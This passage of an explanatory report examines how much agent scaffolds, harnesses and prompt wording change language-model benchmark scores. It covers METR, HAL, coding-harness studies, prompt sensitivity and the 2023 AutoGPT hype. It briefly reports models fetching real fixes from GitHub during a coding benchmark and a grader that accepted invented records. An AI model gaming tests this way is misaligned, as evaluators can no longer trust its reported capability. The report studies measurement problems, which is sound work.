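A gain of 20 on one benchmark is also worth much less than 20 times the training compute, because a bigger training run improves a model at nearly everything, while a tool such as a calculator helps mainly with arithmetic. Davidson and colleagues make this point and have little confidence in any single estimate. Their survey is better evidence that cheap techniques often matched expensive training on particular tasks around 2022 and 2023 than of the size of any one technique's gain.

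### What METR added to GPT-4

In 2024 METR measured the gains directly, in the tests that Aschenbrenner's essay cites. It assembled 195 tasks, including repairing broken servers, building small web services and answering hard science questions using a browser. It gave each agent up to 500,000 tokens per task, by which point the agent's performance had levelled off.

In the first comparison, the scaffold stayed simple and the model changed. GPT-4 scored 5% after pretraining alone, and OpenAI's June 2023 version scored 30%. Both had the same pretraining, so the rise came from OpenAI's further training.

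METR then kept the June version and improved the scaffold in three stages, which roughly followed a year of its own work. It first moved to OpenAI's format for messages and tool calls, then added tools for editing files, browsing and viewing images. Finally, it had the model propose eight actions at every step and used a second model, fine-tuned on 8,947 human ratings of actions, to choose among them. The score rose from 30% to 38%, but the difference was not statistically significant, and each figure has a margin of error of about 6 points.

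METR tentatively concluded that it is hard to improve a model dramatically once its developer has competently trained it to act as an agent. OpenAI's training raised the score by 25 points, about the same as the difference between GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 in METR's best scaffold. But METR had spent only a day or two on prompts for the pretrained model, so that model's 5% score was probably too low, and the estimate of training's contribution too high. The estimate of 8 points for METR's own improvements could be too low, because METR lacked full access to the weights and left many obvious techniques untried.

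The size of a reported gain depends on the scaffold used as the starting point, which matters when reading all the later studies. METR also ran GPT-4 in two public scaffolds of the time, AutoGPT and a version of ReAct built with LangChain, and both did noticeably worse than METR's simplest scaffold. If METR had started from one of them, it would have reported a larger gain for the same final system.

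### Large gaps on a public leaderboard

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) at Princeton University provides much of the evidence for large effects. It was designed to test many models in the same scaffolds and record both accuracy and cost, which few others had done. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) reports 21,730 attempts by nine models on nine benchmarks, which cost about $40,000 in total.

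Some of the largest gaps between scaffolds on HAL come from CORE-Bench Hard, a test of scientific programming. *Claude Code*, the leaderboard's page on Anthropic's coding agent, lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 62% with that scaffold. The same model scored 44% with CORE-Agent, which researchers built for the benchmark. Switching from CORE-Agent to Claude Code also raised Claude Sonnet 4 from 33% to 47%. Claude Opus 4.1 fell from 51% to 42% with the same switch, so a user who tested only that model would have rejected the scaffold that worked better for both Sonnet models.

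Gundlach, Brown and colleagues (2026) analysed HAL's results for 18 models. They mostly compared HAL's general-purpose agent, which takes every action by writing Python code, with scaffolds designed for particular benchmarks. In the most extreme cases, switching scaffolds made it about 100 times cheaper to reach the same accuracy. They estimated elsewhere that the price of a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold a year, so a hundredfold saving equals roughly two years of progress. After controlling for price and benchmark, the choice of scaffold also explained more of the variation in accuracy than the choice of model.

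The two-year figure is the top of the range, and even the typical figure depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues point out that many of the same scaffolds would have looked far better compared with an agent without tools. Their results also varied by benchmark. On ScienceAgentBench, the specialised scaffold made models cheaper and more accurate. On GAIA, which tests research and office tasks that require browsing and reading files, the specialised scaffold helped some models and hurt others.

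A grading error caused part of the gap between HAL's scaffolds. Liu (2026), in *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, examined a benchmark in which an agent handles requests from airline customers. HAL's general agent trailed the specialised agent by 13 points on tasks that involved the airline's database. The benchmark grades a conversation only if it ends in one of a few ways. The general agent often sent a closing message and stopped, which didn't count as an ending, so HAL recorded a failure without checking the work. HAL had graded only 51% of the general agent's conversations, compared with 98% of the specialised agent's. When Liu graded the rest from the saved records, the general agent's accuracy rose from 30% to 43% and the gap disappeared.

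Liu also found that HAL had counted some model calls twice when adding up costs. The cost was exactly double in 70 of the 134 runs with usable logs and correct in 46. HAL's maintainers confirmed both errors. If the double counting affects Gundlach and colleagues' data, a true cost ratio of 100 could appear as 50 or 200. The largest savings would remain after correction, but many modest ones might not. Gundlach and colleagues also analysed the airline benchmark, so at least one advantage for a specialised scaffold in their data is partly an artefact.

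### Comparisons that found little difference

METR publishes estimates of each model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Critics wondered whether METR's general-purpose scaffolds made these estimates too low, since Anthropic and OpenAI had put a lot of work into their own scaffolds, Claude Code and Codex. In February 2026, METR tested this with Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.

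Neither Claude Code nor Codex was clearly better than METR's own scaffolds. METR repeatedly drew random samples of its results and recalculated the time horizons to see how much the comparison depended on the particular tasks. Claude Code beat METR's simple loop in 50.7% of these samples. Codex beat METR's scaffold in 14.5%, so it was more likely worse than better, but neither difference was statistically significant. Giving Claude Code four times as many tokens barely changed its result.

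The transcripts suggest that the products had no advantage because their makers designed them for users who check in on the work, while METR ran them without a user. GPT-5 in Codex, for example, sometimes ended a run by offering to do more if the user wanted.

In *Harness or Model?*, Arjmandi (2026) made a similar comparison on 80 programming tasks, kept private so that the models could not have seen the answers in training. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 48.8% in Anthropic's own harness and 50.0% in deepagents, a harness that works with any company's models. GPT-5.5 solved 55.6% in OpenAI's harness and 54.4% in deepagents. But the uncertainty was large, and for Opus the data are compatible with anything from a 10-point disadvantage for Anthropic's harness to a 7.5-point advantage. Arjmandi notes that the similar scores don't show that the harnesses are equally good.

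Liu and Han (2026), two researchers at Shandong University, asked in *What Does a Harness Buy?* how large a difference has to be to be meaningful. They ran seven models in three coding harnesses on SWE-bench Verified, a checked set of 500 SWE-bench problems. Claude Code and OpenCode are full products that use compaction on long tasks. The third harness, mini-SWE-agent, gives the model little more than a command line. They blocked internet access because in early runs the DeepSeek and Qwen models had fetched the real fix from GitHub in 71% of attempts.

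On the 45 hardest problems, a typical rerun with the same model and harness changed 13% of the outcomes, from pass to fail or the reverse. Switching the harness also changed 13%, and switching the model changed 26%.

These changes mostly cancel out in the final score. Thirteen per cent of 45 is about six problems, and if three are gained and three lost, the score stays the same. But chance differences can also look like progress. In one run of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the easier problems, the three harnesses finished within 0.2 points of each other. In the next run, mini-SWE-agent was 3.4 points behind OpenCode, a gap that would have been statistically significant on that run alone. Over both runs, the gap was 1.8 points and no longer significant.

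Liu and Han calculate that a test with 45 problems would detect a true difference of 13 points only about half the time. With 445 problems, it would detect a difference of 5 points four times out of five. Most comparisons of scaffolds use a single run, and many use a few dozen tasks. Liu and Han cite another team that ran one unchanged system ten times on SWE-bench Verified and saw its score vary by up to 6 points. If a vendor advertises a gain of 2 or 3 points from a single run, the gain may therefore be due to chance.

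On the larger set of problems, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by 0.2 points on average across four models, and the data rule out an average difference of more than about 1.2 points either way. This is the best evidence that a good scaffold can be very simple.

In two other coding studies, changing the scaffold also did little to raise success rates. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) tested models in three scaffolds on 642 tasks. Differences between tasks explained 32% of the variation in whether an attempt succeeded, the choice of model 2.7%, and the choice of scaffold 0.3%. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) ran four models through 58 chains of coding requests. No model succeeded more often in any of three more elaborate harnesses than in mini-SWE-agent, and in five of the twelve comparisons the model did clearly worse in the elaborate harness.

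### Why some gaps are large

Many of the largest gains are large because the baseline was poor. Liu and Han describe a harness that scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a complete one, a gain of 54 points. Guo and colleagues collected results from WebArena, a test of using websites, on which GPT-4o scored 13.1% without a harness and 54.6% with the best one. Part of that gain comes from giving the model a way to operate a browser. The worst harness on their list scored 19.2%, 35 points below the best, although the harnesses' makers didn't test them under matched conditions.

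Anyone who starts from such a poor baseline will see a real improvement, but these numbers aren't evidence that a competent developer could gain another 50 points.

The gain also depends on the kind of task. In Arjmandi's study, the near-tie for Opus 4.8 combined two opposite results. Anthropic's harness was 9.0 points behind on 61 tasks from software repositories and 23.7 points ahead on 19 programming-contest problems. Weighted by the number of tasks, these almost cancel: (61 × −9.0 + 19 × 23.7) ÷ 80 ≈ −1.2. A different mix of tasks would have produced a clear winner. GPT-5.5 showed no such pattern, and Arjmandi chose this split after seeing the results, so another study needs to confirm it.

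Harnesses should matter most when a task runs into a limit that the harness controls. *Same Model, Different Harness* (Lewis, 2026) restricted a model to a context window of 20,480 tokens, far less than current models normally have. One version of the harness kept the whole conversation in order. The other shortened old tool results as the window filled and intervened when the model repeated itself or stalled. The model solved 43 of 169 SWE-bench problems with the first version and 72 with the second. The second version also helped three other models without being adjusted for them. With a normal window, most of these problems would presumably never have reached the limit. ARC-AGI-3 is an extreme case because its games are long and its official harness loses earlier information.

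Even good harnesses can suit some models badly. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Right Fit*, tested 66 combinations of models, harnesses and benchmarks. On 63 tasks from Terminal-Bench 4, a set of hard command-line problems, two widely used harnesses gave opposite rankings:

| Model | OpenHands | Pi | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 57.1% | 30.2% | −27.0 points |
| GPT-6 Astra | 49.2% | 60.3% | +11.1 points |

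Opus 5's score drops by 17 tasks, which is unlikely to be noise. If reruns changed 13% of outcomes here, as they did on Liu and Han's hardest problems, about eight tasks would flip by chance. Even if all eight flipped in the same direction, they would explain only about half the drop. Astra's gain of seven tasks is less certain, because each score comes from one run.

Small design choices caused some of these failures. Pi's command line has no time limit by default, so a command that never finishes leaves the model waiting until the test is over. This happened in 34 runs on two of the benchmarks. Astra usually set its own time limits and did well with Pi's sparse design. OpenHands stops a run after the model repeats the same failed action several times. That rule ended 55 runs. Kimi K3, an open-weight model, accounted for 48 of them because it kept sending an edit command with a required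 part missing. In one of those runs, Kimi had worked out a design that passed in two other harnesses, but OpenHands stopped the run before Kimi had written any code.

Liu and Han found a similar fault behind one of the few clear differences they saw between harnesses. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points below the other two harnesses. When a response hit the length limit, Claude Code prompted the model to continue, while OpenCode didn't. OpenCode lost 33 attempts that way. But with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the hardest problems, OpenCode led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points.

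Averages over models therefore hide real effects in particular pairs of model and harness. This reconciles much of the evidence, since a study can find that no harness is best overall and also find that changing the harness adds 14 points for one model.

### Do better models need less scaffolding?

If scaffolds mainly compensate for a model's weaknesses, their effect should shrink as models improve. Public results on SWE-bench Verified fit this idea. The table uses scores that Guo and colleagues collected for four Claude models. The last column gives the share of the worst scaffold's failures that the best scaffold eliminated.

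| Model | Worst scaffold | Best scaffold | Spread | Failures eliminated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 33.6% | 53.6% | 20.0 points | 30% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 52.8% | 63.7% | 10.9 points | 23% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.9% | 72.7% | 7.8 points | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 76.8% | 80.9% | 4.1 points | 18% |

The spread in percentage points falls by four-fifths. Some of that drop is unavoidable, because a model that already solves 77% of the problems has less room to improve. The share of failures eliminated, which accounts for this, falls less sharply.

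The comparison also isn't fair to the newer models, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet has results from six scaffolds, including one from June 2024, and the others have only three or four. The gap between the best and worst scores tends to widen as people try more scaffolds. Reasoning settings and the number of attempts also differ. For Opus 4.5, the lowest-scoring scaffold in the table is mini-SWE-agent, which is roughly 100 lines of Python. OpenHands, with all its extra features, scored only 0.8 points more.

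On Terminal-Bench 2.0, an earlier version of the command-line test, Guo and colleagues found no such convergence. Among the twenty models with results from at least three harnesses, the median spread was 13.6 points. Claude Opus 4.6, which is newer than any model in the table, ranged from 58.0% in Claude Code to 76.4% in a harness called Meta-Harness. These are public submissions, and the top teams had a strong incentive to tune their harnesses for the benchmark. Still, the results show that the narrow spread on SWE-bench doesn't hold for every benchmark.

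Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, tested the idea in a planned experiment and recorded the predictions in advance. Five models each worked in three scaffolds: a simple loop, a team in which one copy plans, another acts and a third reviews, and a two-stage version that plans first and then executes. Starace predicted that stronger models would be less sensitive to the choice. After excluding attempts that failed because of a software fault on Anthropic's side, the gaps between best and worst scaffold were:

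| Model, weakest to strongest | Easier questions | Harder questions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25 points | 26 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13 points | 22 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 points | 28 points |

The prediction held on easier questions but failed on the harder set, where Opus scored 56% in the simple loop and 84% with the planning team. One interpretation is that scaffolds help most near the limit of a model's ability, which rises as models improve. Opus needs no help with easy questions but can still benefit on hard ones.

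The 28-point gap shrinks to 14 if the attempts with the software fault count as wrong answers. The simple loop also had different tools from the other two scaffolds, with a browser instead of a search tool, and no text editor. The planning team and the two-stage version had identical tools, and their estimated benefits for Opus are nearly the same in Starace's statistical model. The tools could therefore account for much of the gap. Starace also turned off the models' built-in reasoning to save money, and a scaffold that makes a model plan may help much less when the model would have planned anyway.

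So the spread has narrowed on one popular coding benchmark, and there is no good evidence that it has narrowed in general.

### Accuracy against cost

Harness choice affects cost more consistently than it affects accuracy. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* reports that tokens per solved task varied by up to 40 times between harnesses, while success rates for the same model differed by no more than 8 points. Gundlach and colleagues' hundredfold figure concerns price at equal accuracy, and most of the null results concern accuracy, so they conflict less than they appear to.

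Well-made harnesses usually differ much less than that. In Liu and Han's tests, the most expensive harness cost 8% more than the cheapest for Claude Opus 5.5 and three to four times as much for GLM-5.3-Flash. At Gundlach and colleagues' rate of price decline, prices fall by a factor of three to four in about half a year. GLM did not perform detectably better in the more expensive harness. Over two runs, it solved 41 of 90 problems in Claude Code and 36 in OpenCode, and each solution cost about three times as much in Claude Code.

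The differences come from how much text the harness sends at each step, how much history it keeps and how many steps the model takes. Claude Code's instructions and tool descriptions take up 16,600 tokens, compared with 800 for mini-SWE-agent. But with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, mini-SWE-agent used the most tokens of the three harnesses, because the model took 141 steps in it, compared with 104 in Claude Code, and every step resent the growing history.

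Higher spending can coincide with lower scores. In Li, Zhou and colleagues' tests, GPT-6 Astra scored 60.3% on Terminal-Bench 4 at $4.66 per task in the Pi harness, and 52.4% at $19.94 per task in a harness made by DeepSeek.

HAL is not the only cost comparison with errors. In August 2026 Arjmandi reported that deepagents cost 2.6 times as much as the company's own harness with Opus 4.8, and 1.8 times as much with GPT-5.5. The software had counted stored input twice for deepagents, and the corrected ratios are 1.3 to 1.6 for Opus and about 1.2 for GPT-5.5. Some of the Opus runs left no usage records, so the true Opus ratio could be anywhere from 0.7 to 2.3, depending on which harness those runs belong to. The connection between harness and model can also affect cost. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) describes a test of twelve harness configurations connected through one gateway,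 in which Claude Code got almost no discount for repeated input while the others got 56% to 85% of their input from storage.

A harness that lowers costs can also raise the success rate. If it halves the cost of an attempt, a user can make two attempts for the same money and, given a reliable way to tell which one worked, succeed more often. A comparison that gives each harness one attempt per task does not measure this benefit.

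### Thirty-five releases of one coding tool

*Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) tested whether scaffolds are getting better over time, which comparing products at one moment can't show. It ran 35 consecutive releases of Qwen Code, Alibaba's command-line coding agent, with the same locally hosted Qwen model. Each release attempted 50 tasks twice, for a total of 3,500 runs. Alibaba designs Qwen Code for Qwen models, so a poor match between model and scaffold is unlikely to explain the results.

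According to Liu and Han's summary, the 35 releases brought no significant gain, and token use nearly doubled. If developers had been steadily uncovering latent capability through better scaffolding, the later releases should have scored higher.

The experiment had a reasonable chance of detecting a trend. If reruns change 13% of outcomes, random variation would move each release's average by about 2.5 points, and a steady rise of five points across all 35 releases would be easy to see. But one tool with one model is a narrow sample. The developers may have been adding features that users wanted but the tasks didn't require, or that only a stronger model could use.

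These releases are also similar to one another, as are the harnesses in most of the null results. Nearly all of them run one main loop in which the model issues commands, reads the output and continues. A tie among them suggests that developers have already found most of the gains this design can offer on ordinary coding tasks. It is much weaker evidence about untried designs, since a few dozen hand-built harnesses are a small sample of the possible ones.

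## Which prompting gains are real and which are artifacts

A new prompt can raise a score without making the model better at the task. Someone may have tried many prompts and kept one that scored well by chance, or the old prompt may have led the model to give right answers in a form that the grading software couldn't read. Anyone who counts such gains as latent capability will overestimate the overhang.

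### Punctuation, spacing and the order of examples

Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, measured how much scores depend on formatting changes that don't alter a prompt's meaning. For each of 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks, they randomly drew ten plausible formats that differed only in details such as spacing, capitalization, option numbering, and the separator between a label and its text. They kept the instructions, the solved examples and the order of those examples the same.

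The median gap between a task's best and worst prompt formats was 7.5 points. The largest was 76 points, for the 13-billion-parameter version of LLaMA-2, an open model from Meta. Wider searches with 320 formats found gaps of 88 points for the 70-billion-parameter version and 56 points for GPT-3.5, so neither larger size nor extra training in following instructions removed the sensitivity to format.

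In one task, the model sorts short passages into four kinds of stereotype. With the labels "passage:" and "answer:" in the prompt, the smallest LLaMA-2 scored 4.3%, far below the 25% expected from guessing. With a space in place of each colon, it scored 82.6%.

Punctuation can matter this much because a model receives text as tokens, which a tiny edit can change. An introduction to post-training published by O'Reilly gives an example from GPT-3. A prompt ending in "A:" might get a sensible answer about golden retrievers, while the same prompt with a space after the colon might get "dogs dogs dogs" without end. The space can turn one token into two, and different text followed each version in the training data.

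Sclar and colleagues found no reliable rule for choosing a prompt format. Formats that suited one model often didn't suit another. When they made two small changes to a format in a row, accuracy moved in the same direction both times in about a third of cases, which is what chance would produce.

The order of the solved examples matters too. *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them* (Lu, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) showed that reordering the same few examples could take a model from near the best known result to random guessing, and that a good order for one model didn't carry over to another. *Order Matters* (2025) cites a separate GPT-3 experiment in which order alone changed accuracy by tens of points. The original chain-of-thought prompt had eight examples, which can be arranged in 40,320 orders.

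### How sensitive newer models are

Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, ran similar tests on models from 2025, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 with minimal reasoning. They altered the questions in six multiple-choice benchmarks without changing the right answers. The table shows how many points each model lost, on average, to the most harmful change of each type:

| Model | Typos and broken words | Padding, such as quotation marks or blank lines | Added context | Paraphrase |
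|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Romanou and colleagues conclude that the leading commercial models are about as sensitive as smaller open ones, which is fair for typos. But the two commercial models lost less than 2 points from padding, the type of change closest to those Sclar and colleagues made. Even these figures are probably too high, because they record the worst change of each type and come from single runs, so they include some bad luck.

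GPT-5 would probably have done better with more reasoning, but reasoning doesn't fully solve the problem. When Claude Opus 4.5 wrote out its reasoning, its average loss from the most harmful word-level changes fell only from 2.8 to 2.4 points.

Even small effects can change the ranking of closely matched models. Among six open-weight models, a single change to the questions altered the ranking in 63% of cases.

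### Choosing the luckiest of twenty prompts

Suppose a researcher tests 20 prompts on the same 100 questions, and each prompt has a true accuracy of 50%. How high will the highest score be?

Each prompt's score has a standard deviation of √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 100), or 5 points. The highest of 20 random draws from a bell curve is, on average, about 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the best prompt should score about 59.3% (50 + 1.87 × 5). A prompt chosen in advance has a 2.8% chance of reaching 60%, but the chance that at least one of the 20 does is 44% (1 − 0.9716²⁰).

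The expected best score rises with the number of prompts and falls with the number of questions:

| Equally good prompts tried | Best score on 100 questions | Best score on 1,000 questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 5 | 55.8% | 51.8% |
| 20 | 59.3% | 53.0% |
| 100 | 62.5% | 54.0% |

This calculation assumes that every question is a fresh coin toss for every prompt. In practice, a model gets mostly the same questions right and wrong whichever prompt is used, so luck changes the scores less. If the model always gets 30 of the questions right and 30 wrong, and only the other 40 are coin tosses, the best of 20 prompts should still score about 56%, six points above the 50% average, by luck alone.

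Luck widens the measured gap between the best and worst prompt formats by raising the top score and lowering the bottom one. If errors were independent, the highest and lowest scores among ten equally good formats could differ by about 5 points on 1,000 questions. Luck may explain part of the 7.5-point median gap that Sclar and colleagues found, but it can't explain a gap of 76 points.

Vaugrante, Niepert and Hagendorff (2024), in *A Looming Replication Crisis in Evaluating Behavior in Language Models?*, found this kind of selection behind EmotionPrompt, a popular technique that adds a phrase such as "This is very important to my career" to the question. The original paper tried 11 phrases and advertised a relative improvement of 115%, but it emphasised results for the best phrase. Vaugrante and colleagues calculated from the paper's data that the average improvement over all the phrases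 was 4.4% on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, and 2.6% across all the benchmarks.

### Weak baselines and unreadable answers

Luck can't plausibly explain the 78-point gain from removing two colons in the stereotype task, but a researcher who had started with the better format would have seen no gain. The jump shows that the first score was much too low, and gives no reason to expect another jump from a prompt that already works. Similarly, Kojima and colleagues' 42-point gain on StrategyQA vanished when they used a better phrase to extract the answers.

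Some apparent gains arise because the grading software can read a model's answers in one format but not in another. *Format Sensitivity Index* (Mehta, 2026) tested four models on questions from seven benchmarks, using five sets of formatting instructions. One set asked for the answer in JSON, a machine-readable format, with no other text. Phi-4, a small Microsoft model, usually began its reply with a code-block marker, so the grading software could read only 2.8% of its replies and scored it at 0.7%. When the instructions asked for the answer between two markers, Phi-4 scored over 75% on the same tasks. A developer who switched from the first format to the second could report a gain of more than 70 points.

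Not every model failed this way. On average across the seven tasks, the gap between the best and worst formats was 76 points for Phi-4 but only 2.4 for Qwen-2.5-72B, the largest model tested. Mehta also capped each reply at 24 tokens, which probably cut off many answers when the instructions asked for reasoning first.

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that much of the prompt sensitivity reported in the literature comes from bad grading. They tested seven models with 12 prompts and had another model judge whether each answer was right. On a set of school science questions, scores for Gemma-2, a small open model from Google, varied across prompts with a standard deviation of 28 points under the usual automatic scoring and 0.5 points under the judge. For maths, a rule-based grader that recognises equivalent expressions gave results as stable as the judge's.

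In Sclar and colleagues' data, the effect of formatting also depended on the scoring method. When they required the output to begin with the expected answer, 24% of single formatting changes moved accuracy by at least five points. When they instead checked which valid answer the model assigned the highest probability, 11% did.

But grading doesn't explain all the differences between prompts. Hua and colleagues had people check the answers to 50 questions from each of six benchmarks. For 27% of the questions, some prompts produced a right answer and others a wrong one. These differences mostly cancelled out in the averages.

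A grader can also accept wrong answers. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (Zhang, Motaali and colleagues, 2026) examined a data-collection benchmark whose grader checked submissions for completeness and consistency but never compared the records with the true ones. Invented records scored 0.987 out of 1, the same as correct records. An empty file with a tidy report scored 0.648. A prompt that only improved the report could therefore raise an agent's score.

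### Test answers in the prompt

Solved examples in a prompt sometimes come from the test itself. Tau-bench, a test of customer-service agents, includes an agent that loads solved examples into its prompt. Princeton's Holistic Agent Leaderboard reported that these examples overlap with the test set and excluded that agent from its analysis.

Suppose the prompt contains the answers to 10 of 100 test questions. A model with a true accuracy of 50% could copy those 10 answers and get half of the other 90 right, for a score of 55%. The five extra points would disappear on new questions.

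A developer can leak information about a test into a prompt without copying any of the test's content. If they read an agent's failures on the test and add a hint for each one, the prompt gradually fills with information specific to that test. Some of the hints may also help on other tasks, but the developer can no longer use the same test to find out which ones do.

### Fifteen tasks on tau-bench

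Zhang, Motaali and colleagues also measured how much the choice of scaffold matters on tau-bench. They ran three models in the four scaffolds that come with the benchmark, on the same 15 tasks from an online shop, once each. Another model played the customer. The table shows how many tasks each combination completed:

| Scaffold | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool-calling | 11 | 10 | 10 |
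| Few-shot (adds solved examples) | 11 | 8 | 9 |
| Act (writes actions as text) | 10 | 9 | 10 |
| ReAct (writes a thought before each action) | 8 | 7 | 6 |

GPT-4o's score fell from 10 tasks to 6, a drop of 27 points, when only the scaffold changed. Its ranking also changed, from a tie with Sonnet in the act scaffold to last place in ReAct.

The 27-point difference comes from four tasks. GPT-4o's result differed between tool-calling and ReAct on eight tasks, with tool-calling winning six and ReAct two. Eight tosses of a fair coin split at least that unevenly 29% of the time, so the difference isn't close to statistical significance. If the same pattern held over 60 tasks, the split would be 24 to 8, and chance would produce one at least that uneven only 0.7% of the time.

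Luck alone can produce gaps of this size. If GPT-4o had a 60% chance of completing each task in every scaffold, its best and worst scores would differ by about 26 points on average. This is an upper estimate because some tasks are reliably easy or hard. When the researchers repeated Sonnet's tool-calling run with identical settings, two of the 15 outcomes changed, raising its score from 73% to 87%. At that rate of change, four equally good scaffolds would differ by about 14 points.

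ReAct came last for all three models. If the scaffolds were equally good, the chance of the same one coming last all three times would be about 1 in 16, so the effect may well be real. Fifteen tasks are too few to show how large it is, and Zhang, Motaali and colleagues present the numbers only as estimates.

### Politeness and other popular tricks

*Prompting Science Report 1* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025), from the Wharton School, tested popular advice about prompts by asking GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini 198 PhD-level science questions, 100 times each per prompt. It counted how many questions each model got right every time, at least 90 times, or in a majority of attempts.

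GPT-4o scored about the same overall by all three standards whether the prompt said "Please answer the following question" or "I order you to answer the following question". GPT-4o-mini scored about 7 points higher with "please" by the majority standard, but there was no significant difference by the other two.

The wording could make a large difference on individual questions. GPT-4o's success rate was 61 points higher with one phrase on one question, and 63 points higher with the other phrase on a different question. Anyone who tried the two phrases on only a few questions could easily conclude that politeness works, or that giving orders does.

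The choice of scoring standard affected the results more than polite wording did. Removing an instruction about how to format the answer reduced the share of questions that GPT-4o got right every time by 8.6 percentage points, and GPT-4o-mini's share by 12.1 points. By the majority standard, the removal had no significant effect on either model. The instruction apparently made the models more consistent without changing which answer they usually gave.

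*Mind Your Tone* (Dobariya and Kumar, 2025) reported that GPT-4o scored 84.8% with very rude prompts and 80.8% with very polite ones, a statistically significant difference over ten runs. But the test had only 50 questions, so a four-point difference is two questions. Ten runs can show that the difference is repeatable on those questions, but not that it would appear on 50 others.

A wider study, *Does Tone Change the Answer?* (2025), tested three other models on six subjects. Most differences weren't significant, but neutral or very polite prompts generally did better than very rude ones. Tone therefore seems to have a small effect at most, and not in a consistent direction.

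Other tricks have done little better. Vaugrante and colleagues tested several on six models, using 750 questions they had checked for errors. Telling a model to act as an expert and adding emotional phrases each raised accuracy by about 1 point on average, but neither gain was significant. Repeating the question helped the two Llama 3 models but not the other four. Even "Let's think step by step" had no effect on average, partly because some of the newer models already reasoned without it.

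### Tests for a real gain

The simplest protection against a lucky choice of prompt is to hold out some questions, choosing the prompt on one set and reporting its score on the other. In the 20-prompt simulation, the winner would average 59.3% on the first set and 50% on the second. The second set works only once, because a researcher who sees the result and then looks for another prompt is selecting on that set too. Holding out whole tasks is stricter, since it also shows whether the prompt helps with kinds of questions it wasn't written for.

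Running a prompt repeatedly on the same questions shows how much its score varies by chance, but testing whether a gain extends to other questions requires a larger set. A sound test should do both and compare the two prompts question by question, as in the coin-toss calculation for GPT-4o.

A gain that appears in several models is less likely to be an accident of one model's training. Example orders and formats that work well in one model mostly don't transfer to others. The gains from chain-of-thought prompting on maths do transfer, at least among large models. A gain that doesn't transfer can still be real. On software tasks, *Aging of Prompt Engineering Techniques Across LLM Versions* (2026) found that solved examples helped weaker models most and did little for GPT-4o, or even made it worse. A company using one of the weaker models can still benefit from them.

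Both prompts should also get the same budget, including the effort of writing them. In the simulation, if a researcher tries 20 versions of a new prompt and only one of the old, the new prompt gains an advantage of about nine points by luck. Trying 20 versions of each removes that advantage on average.

A fair comparison also gives both prompts the same amount of computation. Suppose a model gets 60% of two-answer questions right, and a new prompt that uses five times as much computation raises this to 65%. Running the old prompt five times and taking the majority answer could reach 68%, if the errors are independent. Wei and colleagues' row of dots was a related check, which ruled out extra tokens alone as the source of the chain-of-thought gain.

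## The 2023 expectation that AutoGPT would make GPT-4 autonomous

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. About two weeks later, two small programs appeared that ran it in a loop, so it could work towards a goal without a person typing each instruction. Many people expected the loop to turn GPT-4 into an autonomous worker. Since the programs didn't change the model's weights, this expectation fit the overhang view that GPT-4 could already carry out long projects and lacked only the software to keep it going.

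### How the two programs worked

BabyAGI was the simpler one. Yohei Nakajima, who runs a venture capital firm, shared the original on 28 March and then cut it down to 140 lines, 105 of them code. The user supplies an objective and a first task. The program then repeats five steps:

1. It takes the first task off a list.
2. It sends the model the objective, the task and any relevant results from earlier tasks. The model's reply counts as the result.
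3. It saves the result in a vector database, which stores texts as lists of numbers so that the program can look up passages with a similar meaning.
4. It shows the model the objective, the latest result and the remaining list, and asks for new tasks.
5. It asks the model to put the list in order of priority, and starts again.

Nakajima calls the prompts in steps 2, 4 and 5 "agents", but all three go to a language model that can only write text. According to LangChain's *BabyAGI* documentation, without tools the program makes a list of tasks but gets no concrete results. Nakajima also wrote that the name, which came from people's reactions, did not imply that the program was AGI (artificial general intelligence).

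The game designer Toran Bruce Richards released AutoGPT on 30 March. It let GPT-4 use tools. The user gives the agent a name, a role and up to five goals. At each step GPT-4 chooses a command, such as searching the web or writing a file. The program carries out the command, saves the result and prompts GPT-4 for the next one.

Running AutoGPT on GPT-4 was expensive. GPT-4 cost 3 cents per thousand input tokens and 6 cents per thousand output tokens, and AutoGPT resent the instructions and recent history at every step. A step that used 6,000 input tokens and 500 output tokens cost 21 cents, so a run of 50 such steps cost $10.50, whether or not it succeeded.

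### What people predicted in April 2023

Seth Herd, who writes about AI alignment, published *Agentized LLMs will change the alignment landscape* within days of the release. Herd thought it very likely that such programs would "dramatically enhance the effective intelligence of the core LLM", and expected "an internet full of LLM-bots “thinking” up and doing stuff within a year". Herd acknowledged that the existing versions were limited and error-prone, but expected improvements to come easily because people had built those versions in days.

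Investors and technology writers were also excited. Latent Space's *The Anatomy of Autonomy* presented agents as the next "killer app" after ChatGPT. In a podcast quoted by All-In Predictions, the investor Chamath Palihapitiya imagined hundreds of one-person teams using agents to rebuild the software that large companies buy. He thought this would work out "in less than a year".

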